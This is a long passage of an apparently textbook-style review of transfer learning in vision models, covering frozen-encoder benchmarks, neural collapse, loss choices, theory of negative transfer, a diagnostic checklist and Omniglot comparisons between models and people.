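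Zhai and colleagues conclude that linear readout performance poorly predicts how few labels a network needs to learn a new task. This finding matters more for choosing a network to fine-tune than for testing what information a frozen encoder contains.

Self-supervised methods have improved since 2019. In the 2021 CoG tests with frozen encoders, several of them outperformed supervised training, even on unseen classes of ordinary photographs, where Zhai and colleagues had found them weakest.

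### Maps of what helps what

Testing one source, such as ImageNet, on many targets shows only how well that source transfers. In *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir and colleagues collected about four million photographs of building interiors and labelled each one for 26 tasks, including depth, surface direction, edges and object names. They trained a network on each task and tested how well its representation served each of the others, which gave them a map of which tasks help which. Using this map, they could solve a set of ten tasks with about a third of the labelled data needed to train a separate network for each, at nearly the same accuracy.

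All of this was cross-task transfer, because every task used the same photographs. *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021) varied the images as well. It reports more than 2,000 experiments on 20 datasets, sorted into seven image domains: everyday photographs, driving, indoor scenes, aerial, underwater, close-ups and computer-generated. The four task types were segmentation (labelling every pixel with a class), drawing boxes around objects, finding points such as elbows and knees, and estimating depth.

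Each experiment started with a network trained to classify ImageNet. Mensink and colleagues trained it on a source task, gave it a new readout, and fine-tuned it on the target task. The comparison network went straight from ImageNet to the target. The relative transfer gain is

r = (m_source / m_ImageNet − 1) × 100,

where m is the usual score for the target task, with the sign reversed for depth because a lower error is better. If a network scores 40 directly from ImageNet and 44 by way of the source task, the gain is 10%. The table gives the share of experiments with a gain above 2% or a loss of more than 2%, when the network had only a small target training set (usually 150 images).

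| Image domain | Task type | Gained | Lost | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 69% | 17% | 64 |
| Same | New | 43% | 37% | 49 |
| New | Same | 14% | 55% | 242 |
| New | New | 5% | 79% | 154 |

Changing the image domain hurt performance more than changing the task, and changing both nearly always hurt it. Using the full target training sets made the differences smaller, but 64% of the experiments in the last row still lost performance.

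The comparison network had already learned from ImageNet, so these losses are not negative transfer in the usual sense. In every experiment, starting from ImageNet beat starting from scratch. With full training sets for segmentation, the advantage ranged from 5% to 46%. Going from naming objects in web photographs to marking out roads or estimating depth in a different dataset is itself strong transfer, and the comparison network succeeded at it, at least with fine-tuning. An extra stage of training on an unrelated task and unrelated images mostly failed, probably because it replaced general features with more specialised ones.

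All but one of the few successes in the last row began with everyday photographs, which already include streets, rooms and, arguably, scenes like those underwater. To test whether the source should include images like the target's, Mensink and colleagues found the closest source image to each target image and averaged the distances. The rank correlation between this measure and the gains was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they instead found the closest target image to each source image, the correlation fell to 0.06. Having many irrelevant images in the source seems to do little harm, provided it also has relevant ones.

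Whether one task helps another also depends on the direction of transfer, as Zamir and colleagues had found. Within one image domain, training on segmentation helped object detection in five of eight cases, while training on detection helped segmentation in three of ten. Segmentation and body-point detection hurt each other in all five cases. These results are only suggestive because there were so few experiments for each pair.

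The size of the source dataset also mattered. When source and target shared both domain and task type, a larger one helped in 60% of cases and a smaller one in 5%. Mensink and colleagues then cut every source to at most 1,500 images, and the pattern of gains stayed mostly the same. They concluded that large datasets help mainly because they cover a wider range of images.

Their advice was to train on a very large mixture of image domains and to include tasks other than classification. The first part has become standard practice. Most later encoders learned from hundreds of millions of images or more, usually without any task labels.

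### Frozen encoders since 2025

The best encoder still depends on whether the task is naming, segmentation, depth or robot control, though encoders differ much less on naming than on the other three.

Three encoders released in 2025 were trained in different ways. Meta's DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels or text. Google's SigLIP 2 learned mainly by matching images with text. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a clip. Meta and Google tested all three encoders frozen, with readouts trained on top.

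In the paper that introduced DINOv3, Meta's researchers compared it with SigLIP 2 using linear readouts. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 was slightly ahead, by 89.1% to 88.4%. On ADE20K, where the readout labels every pixel of an ordinary scene, DINOv3 scored 55.9 and SigLIP 2 scored 42.7. This score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, from 0 to 100. On indoor depth, DINOv3's typical error was 0.309 metres and SigLIP 2's was 0.494. A linear readout can therefore now recover depth quite well from a frozen encoder that was not trained to estimate it.

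This is good evidence for transfer to new tasks and weaker evidence for transfer to new data. Many of the training images for DINOv2, the previous version, came from searching a web collection for pictures that resembled existing datasets, including ADE20K and the indoor depth dataset. The encoder never trained on those datasets' labels, but its developers chose its images partly with such datasets in mind.

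Encoders can rank differently on video and image tasks. In the V-JEPA 2 paper, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on Something-Something V2 video clips with an attention readout, while image encoders such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 scored between about 50% and 55%. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 scored higher, at about 88% compared with about 85% for V-JEPA 2.

The evidence for robot control is thin. The V-JEPA 2 team froze the encoder and trained a second network on 62 hours of robot video to predict how each action would change the representation. A robot arm then used these predictions to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training video. This is an impressive case of strong transfer, but the experiment didn't compare encoders. Zeng and She did compare them, and found that the best encoder for spatial tasks depended on the robot model.

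In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) passed striped patterns at 36 angles through frozen vision transformers and checked, at nine depths in each network, whether patterns at similar angles had similar representations. In most encoders, this correspondence was clearest in the early or middle layers and then faded. It lasted to about 60% of the way through DINOv2 and DINOv3, but had collapsed after 10% of the way through AIMv2, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece. In a masked autoencoder, it was still increasing at the last layer.

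Mohan and colleagues connect these patterns to known differences in performance. The DINO encoders perform well when frozen, while masked autoencoders score about 75% on ImageNet with a linear readout and up to 87.8% after fine-tuning. On this view, a masked autoencoder keeps low-level detail through its final layers and needs fine-tuning to classify objects well. The match is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of encoder families that also differ in their training data.

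Their argument about AIMv2 is weaker. They say that losing the ordering by angle so early is implausible in a general-purpose encoder. But their linear readouts could still recover the angle across depths, even where similar angles no longer had similar representations. An encoder can therefore keep information about angle without the ordering, so AIMv2 might still do well on a task that depends on angle.

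## Why transfer fails, and how to find the cause

Training a network to name objects rewards it for ignoring how far away a car is, which way a cup's handle points and where the cup stands in the picture. Developers usually strengthen this effect by flipping some training photographs left to right and keeping their labels. The simplest way for the encoder to get the same label from the readout for every cup is to compute nearly the same numbers for each one, which leaves little information about the handle. The encoder may therefore transfer poorly to a robot that has to find the handle to pick up the cup.

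The encoder doesn't have to discard the handle's direction, since the readout could ignore it. How much an encoder discards depends on its training, so two encoders with the same source accuracy can perform very differently on a later task.

### The differences a set of tasks needs

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, define what an encoder must keep in terms of the tasks that will follow. Take a family H of target tasks, where each task h gives the right answer h(x) for an input x. Two inputs x and x′ are equivalent for this family if

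h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H.

Grouping equivalent inputs gives the family's task-relevant state. This is the coarsest description of the inputs that is enough for every task, because merging any two groups would combine inputs that some task has to tell apart.

This example uses four photographs and two tasks, naming the object and saying which way it points. The last column shows an encoder that has learned to keep only the object's name.

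| Photograph | Name | Direction | Group for naming | Group for both tasks | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, handle left | cup | left | A | 1 | 1 |
| Cup, handle right | cup | right | A | 2 | 1 |
| Shoe, toe left | shoe | left | B | 3 | 0 |
| Shoe, toe right | shoe | right | B | 4 | 0 |

The naming task requires separating inputs into two groups, and the two tasks together require four. Adding a task to a family can split groups but never merge them, because inputs with different answers on an existing task still have different answers on that task. The state must therefore keep every distinction the smaller family required, and it may need to make more.

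The encoder in the table can't support the direction task, whatever readout the tester fits. The proof takes four steps:

1. The encoder computes the same representation, 1, for both cups.
2. A readout uses only the representation, so it gives both cups the same answer.
3. One handle points left and the other right, so that answer is wrong for one of the cups.
4. The same holds for the shoes, so at most two of the four answers are right, which is no better than guessing.

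The same proof works in general. If a representation does not determine the family's state, at least one pair of inputs from different groups has the same representation. The correct answers for those two inputs differ on at least one task in the family, so no readout can be right about both. A larger readout or more labels can't fix this.

The proof requires both inputs to occur in the target data. If 90% of the cups in the target photographs point right and 90% of the shoes point left, a readout can guess the direction from the name and be wrong only 10% of the time. In general, the lowest possible error is the average of 1 − max P(y | r) over the representations r, where the maximum is over the possible answers y.

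Real encoders also rarely give two photographs exactly the same 2,048 numbers. The direction of the handle is more likely to survive as a small difference among much larger ones, and a readout can find it with enough labelled examples, so we should expect lost distinctions to show up mostly as a need for more labels.

### Information in a form the readout can't use

A representation can also retain the direction in a form the readout can't use. Suppose it contains a number that is 0 for left and 1 for right in some photographs and the reverse in others, and the readout can't tell which code applies. Someone who knew the code for each photograph could recover the direction exactly, but the readout can't, because a 0 could mean left or right. Reversing the code in every photograph would be harmless, because the readout would learn the reversed code.

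Meng and colleagues prove that a perfect shared readout exists exactly when no two inputs with different right answers can have the same representation under the allowed codes. If two such inputs can share a representation, the readout must be wrong about at least one of them. If none can, all the inputs that produce a given representation have the same right answer, so the tester can assign that answer to the representation.

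A single frozen encoder is a fixed function, so it has only one code. Incompatible codes can arise when a system combines representations from different encoders. Two networks trained separately on the same data usually put different information in the same position of their representation vectors, so a readout fitted to one will fail on the other.

The theory so far allows any readout, but with a linear probe, keeping more information can make the result worse. Suppose inputs have two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and the task is to tell whether the features differ. If an encoder keeps both features, it loses no information, but a linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four combinations, for the same reason it failed on the earlier two-sign example. If the encoder keeps only whether the features differ, it loses half of the information, but a linear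 probe makes no mistakes.

### Equal source scores, unequal reuse

To test the theory, Meng and colleagues trained some encoders on a source task alone. They trained others with an extra loss, which was lower when a temporary readout could recover a state chosen in advance for the expected target tasks. They then discarded the temporary readout, froze the encoders and fitted new readouts. Their main score, low-shot reuse, is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five label counts from one to 16 examples per state.

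A comparison on CIFAR-100 used nine pairs of encoders matched on the source task. The encoders in each pair differed by an average of 0.0036 on the source task, but those trained with the extra loss were 0.1718 ahead in low-shot reuse. When the source task was ordinary classification, the source accuracies were 0.7535 and 0.7602, and the difference in reuse was 0.0768.

The extra loss, which trains an encoder to preserve a chosen state, helped only when that state suited the later tasks. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, all 15 encoders reached a perfect score on the source task. Over 1,004 new tasks, the encoders trained on the source task alone averaged 0.6410 in low-shot reuse, while those also trained to preserve a state averaged 0.6040. The encoders trained on the source task alone scored higher in all five repetitions.

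Another experiment used a state with three values (match, mismatch and unknown) and tasks that combined the states of two inputs, such as asking whether either was a match. The extra loss raised a score for recovering the state from 0.55 to 0.96 and low-shot reuse from 0.65 to 0.84. When Meng and colleagues replaced the state labels with random ones, reuse was only about 0.25, far worse than with no extra loss, which shows that an unrelated objective can badly damage a representation.

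These gains mostly disappeared with more labels. In the main comparison on held-out tasks, the extra loss added 0.1715 with few labels and 0.0241 with all of them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain with all labels runs from −0.0260 to 0.0992, so that gain could be zero.

In a milder test, Meng and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five related classes. They trained encoders with an extra target that distinguished none, some or all of the classes in each group, and kept source accuracy matched. Reuse rose at every step as the target distinguished more classes, but only by about five points in total, from 0.267 to 0.321 with one network design and from 0.281 to 0.326 with another.

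To test incompatible codes, they took a frozen representation and applied reversible transformations to its numbers.

| Transformation | Reuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| The same one for every input | 0.4099 |
| One of two, depending on the input | 0.3449 |
| One of four | 0.2679 |
| One of eight | 0.1836 |
| A different one for each input | 0.0154 |

Undoing the transformations restored reuse to 0.4096 in every case, so the information had been there throughout. The result shows how badly a readout fails when codes conflict. Because the experimenters imposed the codes after training, it doesn't show that trained encoders develop conflicting codes on their own.

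### Classes that shrink to points

Training can erase far more of the differences within a class than the source task requires. Late in training on labels, the representations of all images in a class move towards their average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. If it were complete, every cup would have the same representation, as in the table of photographs.

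Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, measure it with the discriminative ratio

φ = D_inter / D_intra,

where D_inter is the average squared distance between class averages and D_intra is the average squared distance from an image's representation to its own class average. Suppose a representation is one number, with one class at 0 and 2 and another at 5 and 7. The class averages are 1 and 6, so D_inter is 25, D_intra is 1 and φ is 25. If each class shrinks to half its width, D_intra falls to 0.25 and φ rises to 100.

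In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues split ImageNet into 652 training classes, mostly living things, and 348 test classes of man-made objects. They trained a ResNet-50 with labels on the training classes, froze it, and fitted a linear readout to the test classes. Over 300 epochs, φ on the training classes kept rising, but accuracy on the test classes peaked around epoch 210 and then fell. A network trained for 300 epochs scored 54.4% on the test classes, compared with 55.9% for one trained for 100 epochs.

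They then trained with a projector, a small extra network between the encoder and the final readout, and discarded it afterwards. Accuracy on the test classes rose to 63.1% after 100 epochs and 64.1% after 300, and φ on the training classes stayed lower. A plausible explanation is that the loss acts directly on the projector's output, so much of the collapse happens there and the encoder keeps more variety. The test tasks were all still naming tasks, so the experiment helps explain failures of standard transfer but bears only indirectly on counting or distance.

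Other measurements fit this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that encoders with no variation left within the classes of CIFAR-10 had the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-100. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured collapse layer by layer in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse transferred worse to four other datasets (correlation −0.60) but were better at flagging images that belonged to none of the trained classes (correlation 0.77). Later layers also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the correlations alone don't show that collapse is the cause.

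Collapse doesn't always hurt transfer. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Galanti and colleagues found that collapse extends to new classes, which would then form tight, separate clusters and need few labels. Li and colleagues found that limiting collapse during pretraining improves transfer. A theorem by Wang and colleagues suggests how both could be true. Raising φ on the source classes lowers it on the target classes only above some threshold, and this threshold is lower the further the target data are from the source data. Collapse could therefore help with similar classes and harm distant ones.

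The direction of the collapse matters too. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) relates few-shot accuracy to collapse only along the directions that separate the classes. Such a representation could give all cups the same values along the directions that distinguish cups from shoes, while the values along other directions still vary and might record which way a cup's handle points.

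Full collapse is also rare on large datasets. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), within-class variation is about a ten-thousandth of between-class variation on handwritten digits, but is larger than between-class variation on a subset of ImageNet. This is probably one reason ImageNet encoders transfer as well as they do.

### Losses that raise the source score and lower transfer

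The 2019 study of ImageNet accuracy and transfer traced some poor transfer results to training choices such as label smoothing. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) followed up in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* by training eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine objectives. The standard objective, softmax cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The others included label smoothing, a sigmoid loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, a cosine loss that compares only the directions of the representation and the class weights, and squared error. The table shows accuracies on ImageNet and two other datasets.

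| Objective | ImageNet | Pets, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 92.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 92.9% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 92.5% | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 91.1% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 84.7% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax gained 0.9 points on ImageNet and lost 23.6 on cars. It lost only 0.9 points on pets, probably because many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so training pushes the encoder to distinguish breeds. ImageNet's car classes are broad, so training doesn't push the encoder to distinguish car models.

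Kornblith and colleagues found that every objective that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more and seemed to reduce the variation within each class. Higher ImageNet accuracy is not itself the cause of poor transfer, since squared error transferred by far the worst without significantly improving ImageNet accuracy.

Fine-tuning almost removed the differences in score between the objectives. Averaged over eight datasets, the fine-tuned networks all scored between 85.1% and 86.4%. The scores were close because fine-tuning had to rebuild only the last layers. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that the networks computed very similar representations through roughly the first two-thirds of their depth and diverged only after that.

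### What contrastive training keeps

Contrastive training without labels trains the encoder to distinguish each photograph from all the others, so two photographs of cups must get different representations. In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared a contrastive ResNet-50 with one trained on labels. They fine-tuned both to draw boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. Going from naming objects to locating them is strong transfer. The contrastive network scored 48.5 out of 100 and the label-trained one scored 46.2.

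The label-trained network more often found the right object but drew its box inaccurately. To see why, Zhao and colleagues tried to rebuild the original photographs from each frozen network's last grid of features. They recovered whole pictures from the contrastive network, with objects in the right place and at the right size, but the pictures from the label-trained network were missing large regions and mostly kept the parts that identify the object.

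Contrastive training also discards information. The rebuilt pictures had the wrong hues, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training, which randomly changes a photograph's colours and rewards the encoder for matching the altered copies. This could hurt performance on tasks that depend on exact colour, such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

They also pretrained the contrastive network on 163,000 photographs of faces, which have almost nothing in common with most of the objects in VOC. It scored 45.3, about the same as a network pretrained on 128,000 ImageNet photographs (45.5). They conclude that mainly simple and mid-level features transfer, such as edges and parts of shapes. The contrastive network did not beat the label-trained network on every target. The label-trained network was ahead by 0.2 points on another set of everyday photographs and on street scenes, but this gap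 is too small to mean much.

Wang and colleagues dispute the role of the contrastive loss. Contrastive methods usually include a projector and networks trained on labels usually don't, so earlier comparisons changed both the loss and the projector. Wang and colleagues compared linear-readout accuracy averaged over 12 datasets.

| Training with labels | Without projector | With projector |
|---|---|---|
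| Ordinary loss | 75.89% | 81.68% |
| Contrastive loss | 67.06% | 80.77% |

The contrastive loss did much worse than the ordinary one without the projector, and about as well with it, so the projector accounts for much of the contrastive loss's performance. Both accounts still suggest that variation within classes is what matters, and Islam and colleagues reached the same view by comparing contrastive and ordinary training.

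### Source tasks that differ enough

If a larger family of tasks needs a finer state, training an encoder on more varied tasks should give it more to reuse. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) formalised this idea in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*.

Suppose every task's answer is a weighted sum of two independent hidden features, f₁ and f₂, each with variance 1. The answers to two source tasks are f₁ + 0.1f₂ and f₁ − 0.1f₂. An encoder that captures f₁ but misses f₂ completely has a squared error of only 0.01 on each, which a tester could easily overlook. If the target task's answer is f₂ itself, a readout on this encoder has a squared error of 1, a hundred times larger. If the source tasks' answers had been f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, missing f₂ would have produced an error of 1 on both, and training would have corrected it.

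The diversity of the source tasks, ν, is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ, where w is a task's weight vector. It is 0.01 for the first pair of tasks and 1 for the second pair. The theory bounds the target error by the source error divided by ν, plus the error from fitting a readout to the target labels. When ν = 0.01, the bound multiplies the source error by 100, so a small source error guarantees very little about the target error.

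The number of source tasks doesn't directly affect ν. ImageNet's 1,000 classes amount to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but all of them are about what an object is, and none directly rewards an encoder for keeping information about the object's position or distance. That would explain why an encoder can transfer well to new classes but poorly to the new kinds of question in the benchmark of Zhai and colleagues.

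### Alignment between source and target

Diversity doesn't apply when there is only one source task. Transfer then depends on how closely the target task resembles the source task and on how much source data there was. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculated this exactly for a simple linear network. Each input is a list of D random numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. The source and target tasks each have their own set of weights. The alignment α between the two sets is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

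Pretraining on unlimited source data stretches the representation along the source direction by an amount χ. With target examples numbering a fraction ν₂ of D, the error of a readout on the frozen representation works out as

error = (1 − ν₂) · [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν₂)²)].

A network without pretraining has an error of 1 − ν₂. The term in square brackets is never above 1, so pretraining on unlimited data can't increase the error in this model. With ν₂ = 0.2 and χ = 10, for example, the error is 0.80 without pretraining, 0.62 if α is 0.5, and 0.09 if α is 1.

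Limited source data changes this, because the network also stretches the representation along directions that reflect chance patterns in its sample. In the extreme case, where pretraining reduces the representation to a single direction, the error on a target unrelated to the chance patterns is 1 − ν₁α², where ν₁ is the number of source examples divided by D, up to 1. No amount of target data lowers this error. With ν₁ = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 0.75, and training from scratch does better once ν₂ passes 0.25. This agrees with the impossibility proof, since a representation with one direction left can't distinguish inputs that differ only in other directions.

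Lauditi and colleagues also checked the theory on small non-linear networks. Pretraining on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes lowered the error on two other classes when the network had 200 target images to train on, however strongly it adapted its features to the target. With more target images, strong feature learning on the source task brought less benefit. On artificial functions, transfer from a simple source to a more complex target helped, but the one reverse case they tested did not. The exact formulas assume random inputs with no structure, so they explain how these factors interact but can't predict results for photographs.

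### How pretraining can do harm

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, define the transfer gain as the error from target data alone minus the error after adding source data. A negative gain is called negative transfer. They study linear models that pool the two datasets, where the trade-off in adding source data is easy to see.

If the task is to estimate an average from 10 target measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1/10, or 0.10. Adding 40 equally noisy source measurements whose true average differs from the target's by δ reduces the error from noise to 1/50 but shifts the estimate by 0.8δ, so the total expected squared error is 0.02 + 0.64δ². The source measurements therefore help only if δ is below about 0.35. With 100 target measurements, the same 40 source measurements help only if δ is below about 0.19, because there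 is less noise left to remove and so less benefit to offset the bias they add.

Pretrained weights can also do harm if they are too large. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) analysed this mechanism in a two-layer network in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*. In their model, each input has one part that contains a signal and one that contains only noise. The source signal is u + v₁ and the target signal is u + v₂, so the tasks share u. The new network copies some of its filters from the source network and initialises the rest randomly.

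Training on plentiful, clean source data makes the copied filters large. If u is strong, those filters respond strongly to the target signal, and transfer helps. If u is weak, they have little target signal to amplify, but they still amplify the noise in the target images. Yuan and colleagues prove that transfer then does harm when

‖u + v₂‖² / ‖u‖² ≥ αN₁σ₂² / (N₂σ₁²),

provided the right-hand side is itself large enough. Here α is the share of filters copied, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of source and target examples, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels. With 1,000 source examples, 100 target examples, equal noise and half the filters copied, the right-hand side is 5. The harmful cases are then those where the whole target signal, squared, is at least five times the shared part.

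In simulations with no shared signal, copying filters lowered accuracy below that of training from scratch, but their tests on real images never produced negative transfer. With 20 target classes from CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 scored 68.35% from scratch, 70.95% with filters from a network trained on 40 other classes, and 80.35% with filters from one trained on 80. They attribute the increase to the number of source examples, but the number of classes also doubled, so greater diversity could also account for it.

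### Finding the cause

Suppose a frozen ImageNet encoder does well on birds, but a linear readout of its features picks the correct distance range for the nearest vehicle, out of four, only 40% of the time. Several of the causes above would produce that score. The order of the checks matters, because a later result means little while an earlier explanation is still possible.

1. **Overlap.** The 40% looks like a failure partly because the score on birds was high. The tester should search the encoder's training data for copies of the bird test images and rescore without them. If the bird score falls sharply, the encoder was weak all along and the change of task may explain little.

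2. **Baseline.** The tester should next compare the 40% with the controls described earlier. If a blind guess does as well, the readout has learned nothing useful. If maximal supervision does no better, the labels or the task are the problem. If the same network trained from scratch beats the fine-tuned encoder, the pretrained weights are doing harm, and a different source task is worth trying.

3. **Readout.** The small attention readout recommended earlier, fitted to the trained encoder and to an untrained copy, shows whether the linear probe was the problem.

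4. **Lost information.** If the stronger readout fails too, the tester can fit it to earlier layers. Wang and colleagues found that the features of their label-trained network transferred best just before the last stage. If an earlier layer gives good distances, the later layers discarded them, and the remedy is to use that layer or to retrain with a projector or another loss. If no layer works, computer-generated scenes allow a more direct test. The tester renders pairs of scenes that differ only in the distance to the vehicle, and other pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky. If moving the vehicle changes the representation much less than changing the sky does, the encoder has probably lost most of the information about distance.

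5. **Incompatible form.** This check applies when the representations come from more than one place, such as two versions of the encoder or two cameras with different image processing. The tester fits one readout to each group and one to all of them, using the same number of labels each time. If the separate readouts work and the shared one fails, the groups probably use different codes. Running the same images through both versions of the encoder then gives matched pairs, from which the tester can learn a conversion from one code to the other. If the separate readouts fail as well, the cause lies in one of the earlier steps.

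## Comparing models with people

The tests described so far compared networks with other networks, with guessing or with training from scratch. The idea of strong transfer is based on people, who seem to learn a concept once and then use it for many purposes. Holding a model to that standard requires tasks that both people and models can attempt. It also requires evidence that people do transfer concepts this broadly, and that evidence is mixed.

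### One character, five uses

Lake and colleagues based their comparison on handwriting. Their dataset, Omniglot, contains characters from 50 alphabets, with recordings of the pen strokes that produced them. In 2015 they challenged researchers to build a single model that could do five things as well as people:

- recognise a new character after seeing one example
- split a new character into the strokes a person would use to draw it
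- draw new examples of a character after seeing one
- invent characters for an unfamiliar alphabet after seeing a few of its characters
- invent characters freely.

Omniglot's test characters are new and the question changes from task to task, but all the drawings come from one collection. Omniglot is therefore a test of cross-task transfer in the grid.

In the recognition task, the learner gets one image of each of 20 characters from the same alphabet and has to match new drawings to them. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, which Lake and colleagues treat as an upper limit because participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), was wrong 3.3% of the time. It did about as well as people, but the figures don't show that it did better.

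By 2018 several neural networks seemed to have caught up. A prototypical network (the ProtoNet of the earlier few-shot comparisons) had an error rate of 4.0%, but on an easier test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and so were less alike. It had also trained on 4,800 characters, compared with 964 for BPL. Three-quarters of the 4,800 were copies of real characters rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and counted as new ones.

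Lake and colleagues retrained the prototypical network for the original test, and its error rose to 13.7%. Adding rotated characters to the training set reduced the error to 6.0%. They also ran a version with only five training alphabets, because most people can read and write only one or a few.

| Learner | Same alphabet, 30 training alphabets | Same alphabet, 5 training alphabets | Different alphabets, 40 training alphabets plus rotations |
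|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | not tested | not tested |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | not tested |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 4.0% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | not tested |

Cutting the number of training alphabets from 30 to five barely changed BPL's error but more than doubled the prototypical network's. The two models evidently solve the task in different ways, even where their scores are similar.

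With enough extra training data, a network can beat the human error rate. ARC, a network that compares two images by alternating its attention between them, reached 1.5% error on the same-alphabet test after training on rotated and distorted characters. But recognition is the only one of the five tasks it can do. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep learning as close to optimal on one-shot classification, but reports much less success at getting one model to both classify and generate.

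### Judging the drawings

The other four tasks have no single right answer, so Lake and colleagues scored them with visual Turing tests. A judge looks at drawings by people and by the model, and tries to tell which are the model's. The score is the percentage of correct judgements. The best score for a model is 50%, which means the judges do no better than chance.

| Task | Judges' accuracy on BPL |
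|---|---|
| Splitting a character into strokes | 59% |
| Drawing new examples | 52% |
| Inventing characters for an alphabet | 49% |
| Inventing characters freely | 51% |

Only three of the 48 judges who looked at the new examples did reliably better than chance. When BPL was trained on five alphabets, judges scored 55% on that task. BPL was least convincing at splitting characters into strokes, where judges were right noticeably more often than chance.

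A good score shows that the drawings look human, but not that the model invents as people do. A model that copied characters from its training set might pass the free invention test, and Lake and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked the neural networks of the time for copying. When those networks drew new examples of a given character, the drawings tended to have smeared strokes or to vary too much or too little. Lake and colleagues doubted that these drawings would pass a visual Turing test, but nobody had run one.

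### How a stroke model moves between tasks

BPL represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program has three levels, each with its own probabilities:

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ).

Here ψ is the character type, θ is one drawing of it, and I is the resulting image. For a capital T, ψ might specify a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that starts at its middle. θ might add the wobble of one person's hand and a slight tilt, and I is the ink on the page. BPL learns these probabilities from the recorded pen strokes in its training alphabets.

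The model uses the same probabilities differently in each of the five tasks. To parse a new character, it searches for the ψ and θ that best explain the image. To redraw the character, it keeps ψ and samples a new θ. To invent a character, it samples a new ψ. If the character has to fit an alphabet, the model favours parts already found in that alphabet.

Recognition takes more steps. The model finds several likely parses ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on for each of the 20 example characters c, with weights πₖ that add up to 1. It then adjusts the strokes of each parse to fit the test image as well as possible:

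score(c) = Σₖ πₖ · max over θ of P(I_test | θ) · P(θ | ψₖ).

Suppose one example has two parses with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their best fits to the test image are 3 and 10 in arbitrary units. Its score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. If another example has two equally weighted parses with fits of 2 and 1, it scores 1.5, and BPL chooses the first example's character. BPL also fits parses of the test image to each example and combines the scores from both directions.

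BPL needs no fitted readout for any of these tasks. Testing whether an ImageNet encoder represents distance requires fitting a readout to labelled examples, whereas BPL can go from recognising a character to redrawing it with no further training. It can do this because its representation describes how the image was produced, and all of these tasks depend on that information.

BPL needs recordings of pen strokes, its search is slow, and its designers specified by hand the ways strokes can join. It also assumes that the parts of a character are largely independent, so characters sampled directly from P(ψ) look simpler than real ones.

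Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, replaced much of this hand design with neural networks. In their model, GNS, one network uses the current canvas to predict where the next stroke starts, another draws the stroke, and a third predicts whether the character is finished. GNS still learns from recorded strokes. They tested it on four of the five tasks, leaving out the invention of characters for a given alphabet.

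GNS made about 23 recognition errors in 400 trials (5.7%), against about 13 for BPL. With so few trials, chance could explain much of that gap. GNS did better than every other model with the same training set. The characters it invented freely had more of the structure of real characters than BPL's did, but their strokes sometimes joined sloppily because no rule forces them to meet. Feinman and Lake judged the drawings by eye and left visual Turing tests for later work.

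### Learning strokes from images alone

*Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for recorded strokes by training a model, DooD, to make its finished drawings match the images. At each step, DooD compares the target image with what it has drawn so far, picks a region where ink is still missing, fits a smooth curve there and adds it to the canvas. The model determines when to stop, after at most six strokes.

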